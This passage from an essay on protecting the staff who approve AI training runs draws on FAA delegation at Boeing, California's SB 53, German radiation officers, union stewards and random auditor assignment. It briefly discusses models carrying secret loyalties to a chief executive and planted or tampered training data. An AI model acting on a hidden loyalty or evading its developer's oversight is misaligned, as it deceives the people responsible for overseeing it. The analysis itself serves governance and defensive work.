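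The extra check also takes time. The company has 30 days to investigate and 15 more to report. The oversight team then has 30 days to propose a response, the review team has 30 to consider it, and the oversight team has 15 to pass on the result. Even without extensions, a unit member could wait 120 days for an answer, and an AI training run could be over by then.

The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) kept the review team but removed one duty. Under the earlier notices, a company had to open a full investigation if its anonymous survey pointed to unreported interference. The FAA called this requirement an error, and companies now only have to evaluate the answers. The change weakened the protection where it was probably most needed, because unit members too frightened to file a report are the most likely to use the survey, though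 a single anonymous answer may give an investigator little to work with. The notice ran until September 2025, and the FAA planned to move most of its contents into its permanent order on delegation.

### Penalties

Supervisors at companies that make large aircraft can personally face civil penalties for interfering with a unit member. This matters because a manager who wants to meet a delivery date may not care much about a fine the company pays.

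Before the new law existed, the FAA had proposed penalties against Boeing under its older rules. *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees* (Werfelman, 2020) describes two from August 2020, both over the South Carolina plant where Boeing builds the 787. For the larger, $1.07 million, the FAA alleged that employees in two ODA units reported to managers outside the approved ODA management between November 2017 and July 2019, and that Boeing put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019. The other, $184,522, concerned pressure or interference during the inspection of a single aircraft on February 26, 2020.

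The FAA accepted that the unit members had done their job properly despite the pressure, but it still proposed the penalties. That seems right, because a rule that applied only when an approver gave in would not protect those who resisted. In February 2021 Boeing settled the allegations about the plant for $1.2 million and paid another $5.4 million for failing to meet the terms of an earlier settlement with the government.

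These are small amounts for Boeing, which lost more than $20 billion over the 737 MAX crashes and the grounding that followed. The FAA's stronger threat is to take back the delegated work. In June 2022, it renewed Boeing's authorization for three years instead of the usual five and asked for specific improvements, including an end to pressure on unit members.

### Two engineers with identical ratings

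In April 2024 the union that represents Boeing's engineers, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), made public a dispute about two of those engineers. In 2022, when Boeing was fitting new electronics to its 777 and 787 aircraft, the two insisted that the company redo earlier analysis of the onboard computer networks with different assumptions, to follow FAA guidance. According to SPEEA (2024), the managers of the 777 and 787 work objected that this would cost money and delay production.

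The managers may have had an arguable case. *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* (Gates, 2024) reports that the guidance was an advisory document last updated in 2013, and that FAA advisories describe a standard way to comply but are not mandatory. After about six months the FAA backed the engineers, and Boeing redid the analysis.

Both engineers received negative performance reviews in mid-2023, and the union says the reviews were identical. Reviews at Boeing affect raises, promotions and the risk of being laid off. The union also says the engineers' manager admitted he had rated them poorly because the 777 and 787 managers, who had lost the argument, asked him to. Boeing still refused to change the ratings. One engineer left the company. The other filed an internal complaint, which Boeing investigated and closed, saying it met neither the legal threshold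 for interference nor the legal definition of retaliation.

Boeing denied retaliating and said its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses. The union asked to see the investigators' report, which Boeing had sent to the FAA, for use in the remaining engineer's appeal against his rating. Boeing refused, saying such investigations are typically confidential. In Fortune (2024), the union's executive director asked why Boeing would hide the report if it was so confident in the investigation.

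On April 18, 2024, the union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles disputes between employers and unions, to force Boeing to hand over the report. The NLRB's docket, *The Boeing Company* (2024), still listed the case as open that October and showed no activity after the charge. The FAA said in April that it was investigating the allegations. Neither agency is known to have published a result, and the outcome of the engineer's appeal is not public either. The union is therefore the only source for the claim that a manager admitted the reason for the ratings.

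If the union's account is accurate, a ban on dismissal would not have protected these engineers, because Boeing did not dismiss anyone. One of them resigned, so the unit lost an independent-minded member just as it would have if Boeing had dismissed him. A rule requiring the board or a regulator to consent to removals would not have applied to a resignation.

A poor rating can also lead to dismissal later. If the company cuts jobs two years afterwards and starts with the lowest-rated staff, it can truthfully say that it followed its usual procedure. A tribunal would then have to trace the redundancy to the rating, and the rating to a dispute that everyone else had forgotten. An approver therefore needs a way to challenge a rating when she receives it.

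The rating also came many months after the refusal. By then the engineers had won the technical argument, so the approval system had worked as Congress intended, and the people who lost had to wait until the annual review to respond. A rule that protected AI approvers only while a training run was waiting for approval would not cover a rating given this late. Protection would have to last at least through the next review of performance and pay.

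The FAA's rules are much broader than a ban on dismissal, but no remedy has been made public. Boeing has not published its reasons for closing the complaint, but the definition of reprisal may not cover this case. It covers changes to pay or retention status, and a performance rating influences both without immediately changing either. It also protects people who report interference, while these two engineers had taken an unpopular technical position. The wider ban on acts meant to influence a unit member's decisions might apply, although a manager could argue that the decision had already been made. An AI company could close these gaps by listing performance ratings in its definition of reprisal and by protecting approvers who refuse a training run as well as those who report interference.

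It could also bar requesters from contributing to an approver's performance rating. Companies often ask an engineer's colleagues to comment on her performance, and the colleagues who know an approver's work best are often those whose requests she has refused. Excluding all of them would remove useful information about the rest of her job. A reasonable compromise might be to let them comment only in writing, so that an investigator could read the comments later. The union would have had a harder case if the managers had asked for slightly different ratings, because two identical reviews are easy to compare.

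### The expert panel, and Boeing's authority since

The expert panel reached a similar conclusion about pay two months before the union went public. Between March 2023 and February 2024 it conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and examined seven surveys. It found that Boeing's reorganization had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it also found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and furlough ranking (the order in which the company would send people home in a downturn), and that this affected how well unit members could do their work.

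Boeing had by then given unit members an internal reporting portal and, in 2022, an ombudsperson, a neutral third party who advises them on concerns at work. The panel's interviewees still questioned whether the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Some also said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the interviews, so they may not have spoken entirely freely. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

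Boeing has since regained most of the authority it had lost. The FAA had stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. The agency renewed Boeing's authorization in May 2025 for another three years. That September it let Boeing issue certificates again in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue all of them from July 20, because it had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own.

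The alternating weeks allow a rare direct comparison between approvers employed by a company and approvers employed by a regulator. The result is encouraging, but it comes from inspections at the end of production, done while Boeing knew the FAA was watching closely. Approving a new design involves more judgment and gives managers more to argue about. The FAA also based its decision on production quality and gave no new figures on how often unit members experience interference or fear retaliation.

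The FAA has kept more of the work on the riskiest design questions. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost ten years of review, it said its own staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026).

### What AI companies do not have

A unit member's authority comes from the FAA, so Boeing cannot cancel it by rewriting an internal policy. AI laboratories have no regulator that appoints their approvers. The company grants the authority, and its leaders can take it back, give it to someone else or decide that a particular change no longer needs approval.

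The two Boeing engineers could also take their disagreement to the FAA, which settled it after they and their managers had argued for six months about what its guidance required. An engineer who refuses a batch of training data of unknown origin has no equivalent authority to appeal to. There are detailed public standards for aircraft wiring, but few for which training data is acceptable. Her manager can present the refusal as a difference of opinion or as bad judgment, and an outsider would struggle to show that he was wrong.

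Boeing also has a commercial reason to tolerate its unit members. It cannot deliver an airliner without a certificate, and if it lost its delegated authority, it would have to wait for a short-staffed agency to do its unit's work. No US regulator has to certify an AI training run before it starts. A laboratory that drove out its approvers would lose their expertise and perhaps some public trust, but it could keep training.

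A laboratory could adopt the FAA's definition of interference on its own, including the part about conflicting duties, along with the annual anonymous survey, which costs very little. The FAA's other methods require an outside body with real power. A board committee or a future regulator could approve each appointment to the list of approvers, give every approver a named contact and rule on disputed refusals. It would need enough staff, because with one official for every 60 approvers, as the FAA's Seattle office had in 2021, it would mostly learn of the disputes that approvers were brave enough to report.

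## Protected review pools

Boeing's unit members form a review pool, a defined group of qualified staff from which a company draws the approvers for each piece of work. An AI laboratory could set up a pool for its training runs and protect every member from removal. This would protect more people than a single officer but fewer than the whole company, so its effect would depend heavily on who belongs to the pool. Leaders who cannot dismiss members may still be able to keep a candidate out of the pool, wait for a member's term to end or send the work to someone else.

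### How a laboratory would set up a pool

The rules must first define who is in the pool. They could list job titles, teams or names, or include anyone whose consent the approval software requires for certain changes. Titles and teams are easy to manipulate. If the pool consists of "the data quality team", a leader can move a troublesome engineer to another team, and she loses her protection without anyone dismissing her. A definition based on required consent is harder to get around, but leadership can still label a sensitive change as routine, so someone outside the requester's team should decide each change's category.

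Members also need qualifications, so that they understand what they are approving. A laboratory might require two years' work on training data and a practical test in which candidates look for planted flaws. Leadership could make the test so easy that any loyal manager passes, or add a requirement that a particular reviewer doesn't meet. The laboratory can prevent the second abuse by applying new requirements only to new members.

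Whoever appoints the members can pack the pool. If a chief executive fills it with compliant approvers, removal protection makes them hard for anyone else to dismiss. Even without a vacancy, leadership that finds forty members too independent can add forty friendly ones and send them the sensitive runs. The rules therefore need to cap the pool's size and prevent requesters from choosing who reviews each run, for example by drawing reviewers at random. Dividing the power of appointment would also help. For example, research managers could nominate candidates and a board committee could choose among them.

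The opposite tactic is to leave vacancies unfilled. Suppose 40 engineers each spend two hours a week on approvals and together handle 200 requests a week, which gives them 24 minutes per request. If 15 leave and the company doesn't replace them, the remaining 25 have 15 minutes per request. The checks become more superficial even though nobody has lost a job for refusing. A minimum pool size would help if major runs had to stop whenever the pool fell below it.

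Members with short, renewable terms have a reason to please whoever renews them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this weakness. A single long term removes that incentive if tail protection covers the period afterwards. Terms should also end at different times. If members serve four years and ten of the forty terms end each year, leadership needs two years to replace half the pool, barring early departures, whereas it could replace everyone at once if all the terms lasted one year and ended together.

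Next, the rules have to name a body that must consent before the company dismisses a member or takes her off the list. This could be a board committee, a regulator or the pool itself. Germany uses something like the last option for elected works council members. An employer can normally dismiss them only for just cause and with the consent of the council or, failing that, a labor court. Leadership could appoint its allies to the body, overwhelm it with cases or stop it from meeting. The last is easy to prevent with a rule that the member stays in place until the body decides.

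Finally, the rules have to list the protected acts. If they cover only a formal veto, a manager can punish someone for the questions they asked before it. The list should include asking where data came from, taking time to inspect it, consulting a colleague or the board, and declining to sign. The rules should also specify which punishments are forbidden, since the dispute at Boeing was about performance ratings. Leadership will probably respond by punishing something just outside the list, such as the tone of an engineer's messages. No list can prevent this completely, so members also need a way to challenge the punishment.

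### Who counts as a covered employee in California

No known law requires an AI company to have a review pool, but California has had to decide which AI lab employees deserve special protection. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

California's general whistleblower law forbids such a developer to retaliate against any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. SB 53 protects reports about dangers that break no law, but only if they concern a catastrophic risk and come from a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents."

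It is unclear how many people that includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad and a narrow reading. Critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in a loss of property. Anyone who works on information security helps prevent such incidents, so on the broad reading a substantial percentage of a laboratory's staff could qualify. On the narrow reading, the law covers only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide.

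An engineer who approves training data could reasonably argue that she qualifies. The definition of a critical safety incident also includes unauthorized modification of the weights that causes injury or damage, and she checks data partly to prevent tampering. Her employer could answer that her job is data quality and that a change the chief executive ordered is authorized. She would learn whether she qualifies only after taking the risk.

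The company also has some control over who is covered, because it decides what each employee is responsible for. It could take an engineer out of the protected group simply by rewriting her job description to leave out safety. SB 53 requires developers to inform covered employees of their rights, but lets them do this by posting a notice in the workplace. The law's other option, a yearly written notice to each covered employee, would be more useful because it would give each of them a record that the company regarded her as covered before any dispute began.

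California's SB 53 does not extend its whistleblower protections to contractors. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, but lawmakers narrowed the text between September 2 and 5, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists removing contractors among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition.

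The lack of protection for contractors is a large gap, because they often outnumber employees in the AI industry and laboratories rely on them to test models for dangerous behavior. The Institute for Law & AI points out that some contractors who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really employees. But a laboratory that wanted unprotected approvers could still hire a contractor to do the reviewing, so a review pool would need a rule that only protected people can give the required consent.

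Even a covered employee can report only certain dangers. A catastrophic risk has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also has to involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

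A secret loyalty does not clearly fit anything on this list. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not cover a cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs the model to commit, however large the harm. A model that secretly takes orders from a chief executive might therefore fall outside the definition. It might not count as evading its developer's control either, because the person controlling it runs the developer. A loyalty that operates without instructions would be more likely to qualify. The approver most likely to find a secret loyalty could therefore be a covered employee and still be unable to report it as a catastrophic risk.

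### What happens if the company retaliates

SB 53's rules of evidence are fairly generous to employees who sue. An employee first has to show that her protected report was probably a contributing factor in her punishment. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. When the burden of proof shifts to an employer in other cases, its explanation usually only has to be more likely than not. If a manager says he dismissed a reviewer for a missed deadline, the company would probably need to show that it dismisses other people for similar delays.

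The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is over. The court has to grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Early relief could matter more than money because a training run can finish quickly. The judge must also consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. This suits a review pool, where a single dismissal can frighten the other approvers. But an order that restores an engineer's salary may not restore her place on the list of approvers, and the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

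The fine is much weaker. An older provision of California's Labor Code lets the state impose up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower protections. SB 53 left that amount unchanged, although it allows penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its other rules. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, which is about $10,000 every eleven minutes.

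A lawsuit could cost the company more. The Institute for Law & AI expects that an employee who won would receive damages, and SB 53 also lets the court award her lawyers' fees. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that gaps in the law's remedies and definitions will make cases long and expensive. Both could be right, since a company with billions of dollars can afford a long case more easily than an engineer who has just lost her salary.

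### Whether a refusal counts as a report

SB 53 protects employees who disclose information, but it does not mention refusing to approve something. An engineer who only clicks "reject" has disclosed very little. If she also writes to her manager that a batch of conversations has no known source and may contain planted material, she has disclosed information to a person with authority over her, one of the recipients the law permits.

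Even then, the law protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a violation of SB 53 or "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Most refusals rest on weaker grounds, because an approver is supposed to refuse when she cannot establish that something is safe, even if she has no reason to believe that it is dangerous.

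She has a better argument if the company has written its approval rules into its safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Suppose the framework promises that no data of unknown origin will enter a training run. Approving the batch would then violate the framework, and therefore the law, so any employee could report it, even one who is not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, which would probably cover her refusal. However, the law protects a refusal only if the activity would result in a violation, while it protects a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe there is one.

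A laboratory could therefore partly protect its approvers by making specific promises, but it could also avoid the obligation by keeping its framework vague. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer can also change its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

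No court is known to have decided whether a refusal alone can be a disclosure under SB 53. Until one does, an employer can argue that it punished an engineer for failing to do her job, not for what she wrote when she refused. A company that wanted to settle the matter could state in its employment contracts that every refusal counts as a protected report, whatever the reason.

### German radiation protection officers

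German law strongly protects radiation protection officers, and a company may need more than one. These officers make sure that the company keeps radiation doses low and follows the safety rules. Section 70 of the Radiation Protection Act (Strahlenschutzgesetz) forbids an employer to obstruct them or put them at a disadvantage for doing their duty, according to the January 2025 text published by the state inspectorate Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg. As with German data protection officers, the employer needs just cause to dismiss one, even in the year after the role ends.

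The Act keeps the group small partly by tying each member to a defined piece of work. An officer must be reliable and have the necessary expertise, and the company must put the officer's area of decision in writing and report it to the authorities, according to a 2020 lecture from Universität Oldenburg. Companies must also report any later change to an officer's tasks or powers, as well as the officer's departure (official guidance in the FIM-Portal's *Bestellung, Änderung der Aufgaben oder Abbestellung eines Strahlenschutzbeauftragten mitteilen*). This makes it hard for a company to quietly redefine the role to exclude a troublesome officer. An AI company could do the same by writing down, for instance, that a reviewer approves changes to the scoring system's instructions, and by telling a board committee whenever that responsibility changes.

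The Act also covers unfilled officer posts. For example, if work could expose workers to more than a certain dose of radiation from naturally occurring radioactive material, the company has to show that it has appointed enough officers for the work to be done safely and given them the powers they need. If it does not, the authority can prohibit the work. Once the work has started, the authority can prohibit it only if the company fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time.

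This requirement is a minimum. A company may appoint more officers than it needs, but few would want to, because each one becomes hard to dismiss. An AI company under a similar rule would have the same reason to keep its pool at the minimum, and would probably argue about how many reviewers are "necessary". An authority can judge this for radiation, where the Act sets a limit of 20 millisieverts a year for most exposed workers, but nobody has an equivalent measure for how many people should check a training run.

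The authority can also declare that someone does not count as a radiation protection officer because they lack expertise, reliability or sufficient powers. This would help against packing, because a company that appointed a figurehead could be left with too few officers. The same power could remove a good officer, but the authority is not the employer and has no production schedule to meet.

Radiation officers have no general veto, but a company that rejects an officer's proposed fix for a safety problem must do so in writing, give its reasons, and send copies to the works council and the authority. If the company doesn't inform the authority, the officer can go there directly. A laboratory whose chief executive can overrule an approver could adopt this rule with the board in place of the authority. Leaders could still go ahead, but they would have to sign a statement that others could read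 later.

One weakness is that the rule on dismissal protects the officer's job rather than the role. A company that removes someone from the role has to keep employing them for at least a year unless it has just cause. A year's salary is a small cost to a leader who only wants someone else to approve a training run. The Act's ban on disadvantages might apply to the removal, but the officer would then have to show that it was a punishment.

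The older version of Germany's law on data protection officers also used a number to decide when protection begins. A claimant lost that protection in the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2019) because the employer did not regularly have more than nine people working permanently on automated processing of personal data. A number is clearer than California's phrase "responsible for". But an employee's protection can then depend on how many colleagues she has, and an employer close to the limit can change that.

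### US union stewards

Many union contracts in the United States give stewards, the workers who handle their colleagues' grievances, special protection from layoffs. When a unionized company cuts jobs, it often has to start with its newest employees, but these contracts require it to lay off stewards last, whatever their length of service. According to *Union Steward Superseniority*, unions have used these clauses since the 1930s, partly to protect stewards from management.

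Exempting approvers from layoffs raises the risk for their colleagues. If a company with 400 engineers lays off 40 at random, each has a 10% chance of losing her job. If 40 engineers are exempt, the chance for the others rises to about 11%, which few people would notice. If 200 are exempt, it rises to 20%. A large pool of protected approvers could make their colleagues resentful and less likely to help them when they refuse a run.

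The NLRB, the US labor board, has limited both the job benefits that a contract can give union officials and which officials can receive them, as the Seventh Circuit's *Local 1384 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1985) recounts. In *Dairylea* (1975), a contract gave stewards priority in layoffs and first choice of overtime, shifts, vacations and days off. The board accepted priority in layoffs and recalls because it kept stewards on the job, where they helped everyone. It presumed that the other benefits were unlawful because they looked like rewards for holding a union position.

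Unions also wanted to protect their elected officers from layoffs. In 1977 the board allowed this for a recording secretary who did no steward's work, but in *Gulton* (1983) a board with different members overruled that decision. It limited the priority to union representatives who "must be on the job to accomplish their duties" under the contract. Other officers did not need it because they could continue their union work after a layoff. A brief from the U.S. Department of Justice quotes an exception from the same decision for officers who perform "steward-like duties", so a person's duties matter more than their title.

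*N.L.R.B. v. American Can Co* (1981), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, shows how large a protected group can grow if a contract sets the limit. The contract at a can factory in Denver protected up to ten officers and grievance committee members, in a local union of about forty people. When the factory closed, the company kept or recalled some of them ahead of workers with longer service. They included a trustee, who looked after the union's property, and a "guard", who watched the door at meetings. The court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's order against both the company and the union.

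The trustee's case was harder than the guard's. He also chaired the health and safety committee and kept raising safety problems with the company until it laid him off. But he had received priority as a trustee, so the administrative law judge and at least one board member considered his safety work irrelevant. He would have had a much better argument if the contract had given priority to people who did safety work. This is another reason to define a review pool by what its members do.

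*Gulton* limits benefits that might encourage people to become active in a union, so it would not directly apply to a laboratory that protected its approvers for other reasons. But its test, whether someone must be on the job to perform the protected role, is a sensible one for approvers. An engineer who loses her job also loses access to the training data and the approval software, so she can no longer refuse a run. A former reviewer who now works on something else would not meet the test, nor would a senior manager who sits on a safety committee but approves nothing. *Dairylea* also suggests that approvers should not receive perks unrelated to keeping them independent. A company can forbid managers to cut an approver's pay for refusing a run without guaranteeing her a raise.

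### Protecting the person or the refusal

These laws protect particular people because of the role they hold. A company could instead protect the act of refusing, whoever does it. It would not need a list, a term or an appointment procedure, and leadership could not defeat the protection by packing the pool or redefining it. The two approaches have different effects:

| Situation | If the rule protects the person | If the rule protects the refusal |
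| --- | --- | --- |
| A reviewer vetoes a run, and her manager dismisses her for a missed deadline | The company has to justify the dismissal whatever its motive | She has to show that the veto was part of the reason |
| An engineer outside the pool refuses to sign a change | She has no protection | She has the same protection as anyone else |
| Leadership expects a reviewer to object and removes her before she does | The company needs consent or a good reason | She has not refused anything, so the rule may not apply |
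| The company dismisses a reviewer for ordinary poor work | It has to go through the whole procedure | It can act as usual unless she brings a claim |
| A compliant approver signs everything | The company has difficulty removing her | The company can remove her easily |

Barring dismissal only for refusing to approve a training run usually restricts the company less, because it can still dismiss people for other reasons. That makes the protection realistic for hundreds of engineers who review each other's code. The drawback is that motive is hard to prove, as it is in US labor law. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit explains that an employer that fires a troublesome union activist breaks the law only if the activism was the reason.

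SB 53's rules of evidence would help approvers, since an employee has to show only that the protected act contributed to the decision. They would also make the protection more expensive. Nearly every approver could point to a recent refusal, so a cautious company would ask its lawyers to check every approver's dismissal. The law would then come close to protecting the person rather than just the act, but no independent body would have to consent to the dismissal first.

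The case for protecting the person is strongest when leadership removes a reviewer before she can object. Experienced managers often know who will object to a change, and can move her to another project a month before they submit it. The FAA's rules partly cover this by protecting unit members who have only considered reporting interference. But it is hard to prove what an engineer was considering, and harder to prove that her manager guessed it. A rule that requires consent for every removal makes such proof unnecessary.

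The law can also reduce the problem of proof without protecting everyone from every dismissal. As the Seventh Circuit describes it, the US Supreme Court distinguished two kinds of employer conduct in *NLRB v. Great Dane Trailers* (1967). Some conduct is so destructive of employees' rights that nobody has to prove a bad motive, and the employer must show that it acted for legitimate and substantial business reasons. If the harm is comparatively slight and the employer offers such reasons, the labor board's lawyers must prove a bad motive.

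A laboratory could similarly distinguish between dismissals by when they happen. If it dismissed or reassigned an approver while her refusal was still in dispute, or during the month before a major run that she would normally review, it would have to justify the decision to an independent body, and she would not have to provide evidence of its motive. At other times, she would have to show that a refusal was part of the reason. The laboratory could then protect many approvers when removing them would do the most damage, and manage them normally for the rest of the year.

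## Rotation and random assignment

Rotation limits how long anyone can serve as a training-run approver. Random assignment prevents the requester from choosing the approver. A company can adopt either without the other. For example, some customs services move officials to a different office at regular intervals, and U4, a research center on corruption, describes this as an anti-corruption measure. An AI laboratory could instead keep the same forty approvers for a decade and pick three of them at random for each run.

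Protection from dismissal helps approvers who want to refuse a training run, but it doesn't change what compliant approvers do, because they never want to refuse. Rotation and random assignment limit how much a requester can gain from having compliant approvers in the pool.

### The chance of drawing a compliant panel

Suppose a laboratory has a pool of N approvers, of whom c are compliant. For each run it draws m approvers at random, and any one of them can veto. The run passes on compliant votes alone only if all m are compliant. The chance of this is the number of all-compliant panels divided by the number of possible panels:

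P = C(c, m) / C(N, m)

C(N, m) is the number of different groups of m people that the laboratory can form from N people. Forty approvers can form 9,880 different panels of three. If ten of the forty are compliant, 120 of those panels have only compliant members, so P is 120/9,880, or 1.2%. Multiplying the chances for each seat in turn (10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38) gives the same answer. With 20 compliant approvers the chance is 11.5%, and with 30 it is 41%.

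If the requester picks the approvers, three compliant members are enough to approve a request, however many independent members the pool contains. If three approvers were drawn at random from a pool of 40, those same three people would make up the whole panel once in 9,880 draws on average. In ordinary code review, the engineer who wrote a change often chooses the reviewer, so a laboratory that extended this practice to sensitive changes would let the requester choose compliant approvers.

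Larger panels are harder to fill with compliant members. With five approvers instead of three, the chances fall to 0.04%, 2.4% and 22%. But each extra approver adds work and another chance of a mistaken veto. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of sound requests, a panel of three blocks 14% of them and a panel of five blocks 23%.

The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that independent approvers always notice a planted flaw. If they notice it only half the time and otherwise sign, a flawed run has a 24% chance of passing a panel of three when ten of the forty members are compliant, and still a 12.5% chance when none are.

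### Resubmission

A requester who gets a veto may simply try again. If each attempt goes to a freshly drawn panel, the chance that at least one of k panels is entirely compliant is 1 − (1 − P)^k. For a pool of 40 and panels of three, this gives:

| Compliant members | One draw | Up to 5 draws | Up to 20 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.2% | 6% | 22% |
| 20 | 11.5% | 46% | 91% |
| 30 | 41% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

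Twenty attempts to get a major training run approved would be conspicuous. Twenty attempts for a batch of training data would be much less so, because an engineer can rename the batch and resubmit it in minutes. A requester who can see the names on the panel can withdraw and resubmit the request, without waiting for a veto, until three friendly approvers come up. Splitting a change into ten small ones can also help get it approved, since each panel may see only a piece that looks harmless.

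The laboratory could prevent most of this by keeping the same panel on a request. A revised version would go back to the people who refused the first one, a withdrawal would count as an attempt, and related changes would go to the same panel. Somebody outside the requester's team would have to decide which changes are related. The laboratory also needs a way to correct mistaken vetoes, such as an appeal to a board committee that reads the panel's reasons. If it allows one new draw instead, the chance with ten compliant members rises only to 2.4%.

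Resubmission is more dangerous when leaders can dismiss people, because they can see from each veto whom to remove. Suppose the pool starts with ten compliant members, and after each failed attempt leaders replace everyone who vetoed with someone compliant. The chance of success within five draws is then about 21%, compared with 6% without dismissals, and roughly half the pool is compliant by the end. Without dismissals, the requester would need about twenty draws to have the same chance. Even if leaders don't replace the people they dismiss, removing 20 of the 30 independent members raises the chance of success on a single draw from 1.2% to 10.5%.

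Protecting the members of a pool does little if the requester can choose the panel or keep redrawing it. The laboratory needs to protect members from dismissal, assign them at random, and limit redraws. Without protection, leaders can dismiss members who refuse, which makes later random draws increasingly favorable to those leaders.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The plants choose and pay their auditors, who visit three times a year to measure wastewater and chimney emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial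 regions.

About half the plants continued under the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things together in 2009. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept. They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (roughly $960) from a central fund, while plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000. Independent engineering colleges also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings. In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

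Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. The plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

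In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the plant had not chosen them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for an AI laboratory, because many of its compliant approvers might refuse a bad run if the requester had no say in their next assignment.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of random assignment, because the researchers introduced it together with the other changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, for instance, a plant can still pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Random assignment also came with some protection from removal, since a plant could no longer dismiss its auditor to get a better report.

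The old system already included rotation. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, yet false reports were common. A plant that had to change auditors could look for another lenient one, so a firm still gained from a reputation for leniency.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), notes that many of the auditors whom the regulator considered most reputable had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. Approvers may similarly leave a pool if careful work damages their careers, even when nobody forces them out. The researchers also doubled government inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. In the preliminary results, this did not significantly reduce pollution, perhaps because an inspection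 was still several steps away from a penalty. Adding reviewers might also have little effect at a laboratory whose leaders can ignore them.

Applying these results to AI is a large step. A second engineer can check the first one's accuracy by measuring the same chimney, but no measurement can establish whether a set of training conversations is acceptable. A laboratory could partly make up for this by planting known flaws and recording which approvers find them.

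### Who runs the draw

Italy has tried random assignment on a much larger scale. Its towns must have professional auditors review their budgets, and mayors chose these auditors until a 2011 reform replaced their choice with a random draw. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that switched later. The timing depended on when the previous auditor's three-year term ended, which mayors did not control. After the switch, towns increased their net budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%.

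The draw continued to face political opposition. In December 2019, during negotiations with the national government, large cities regained the power to choose the head of their committee of auditors. An AI company's leaders could ask for a similar exception, arguing that a panel needs an experienced chair. If the chair can decide what the panel examines, the leaders would regain much of the influence that the draw had taken away.

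Insiders can also interfere with the draw. At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, software was supposed to assign import declarations to customs inspectors at random, allowing for how fast each inspector worked. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues found in *Corruption in Customs* (2021) that certain inspectors handled certain brokers' declarations too often to be explained by chance. About 10% of declarations went to inspectors in such pairings, who cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. Brokers probably bribed the computer staff or the port manager, who had the authority to reassign declarations when an inspector was absent.

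In November 2017 customs handed the draw to an outside company, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. A few months later the computer staff bypassed it, apparently by switching off the process that sent declarations to the company, so 7.2% of declarations never entered the draw. The company eventually noticed by comparing the declarations it had assigned with those that had cleared customs.

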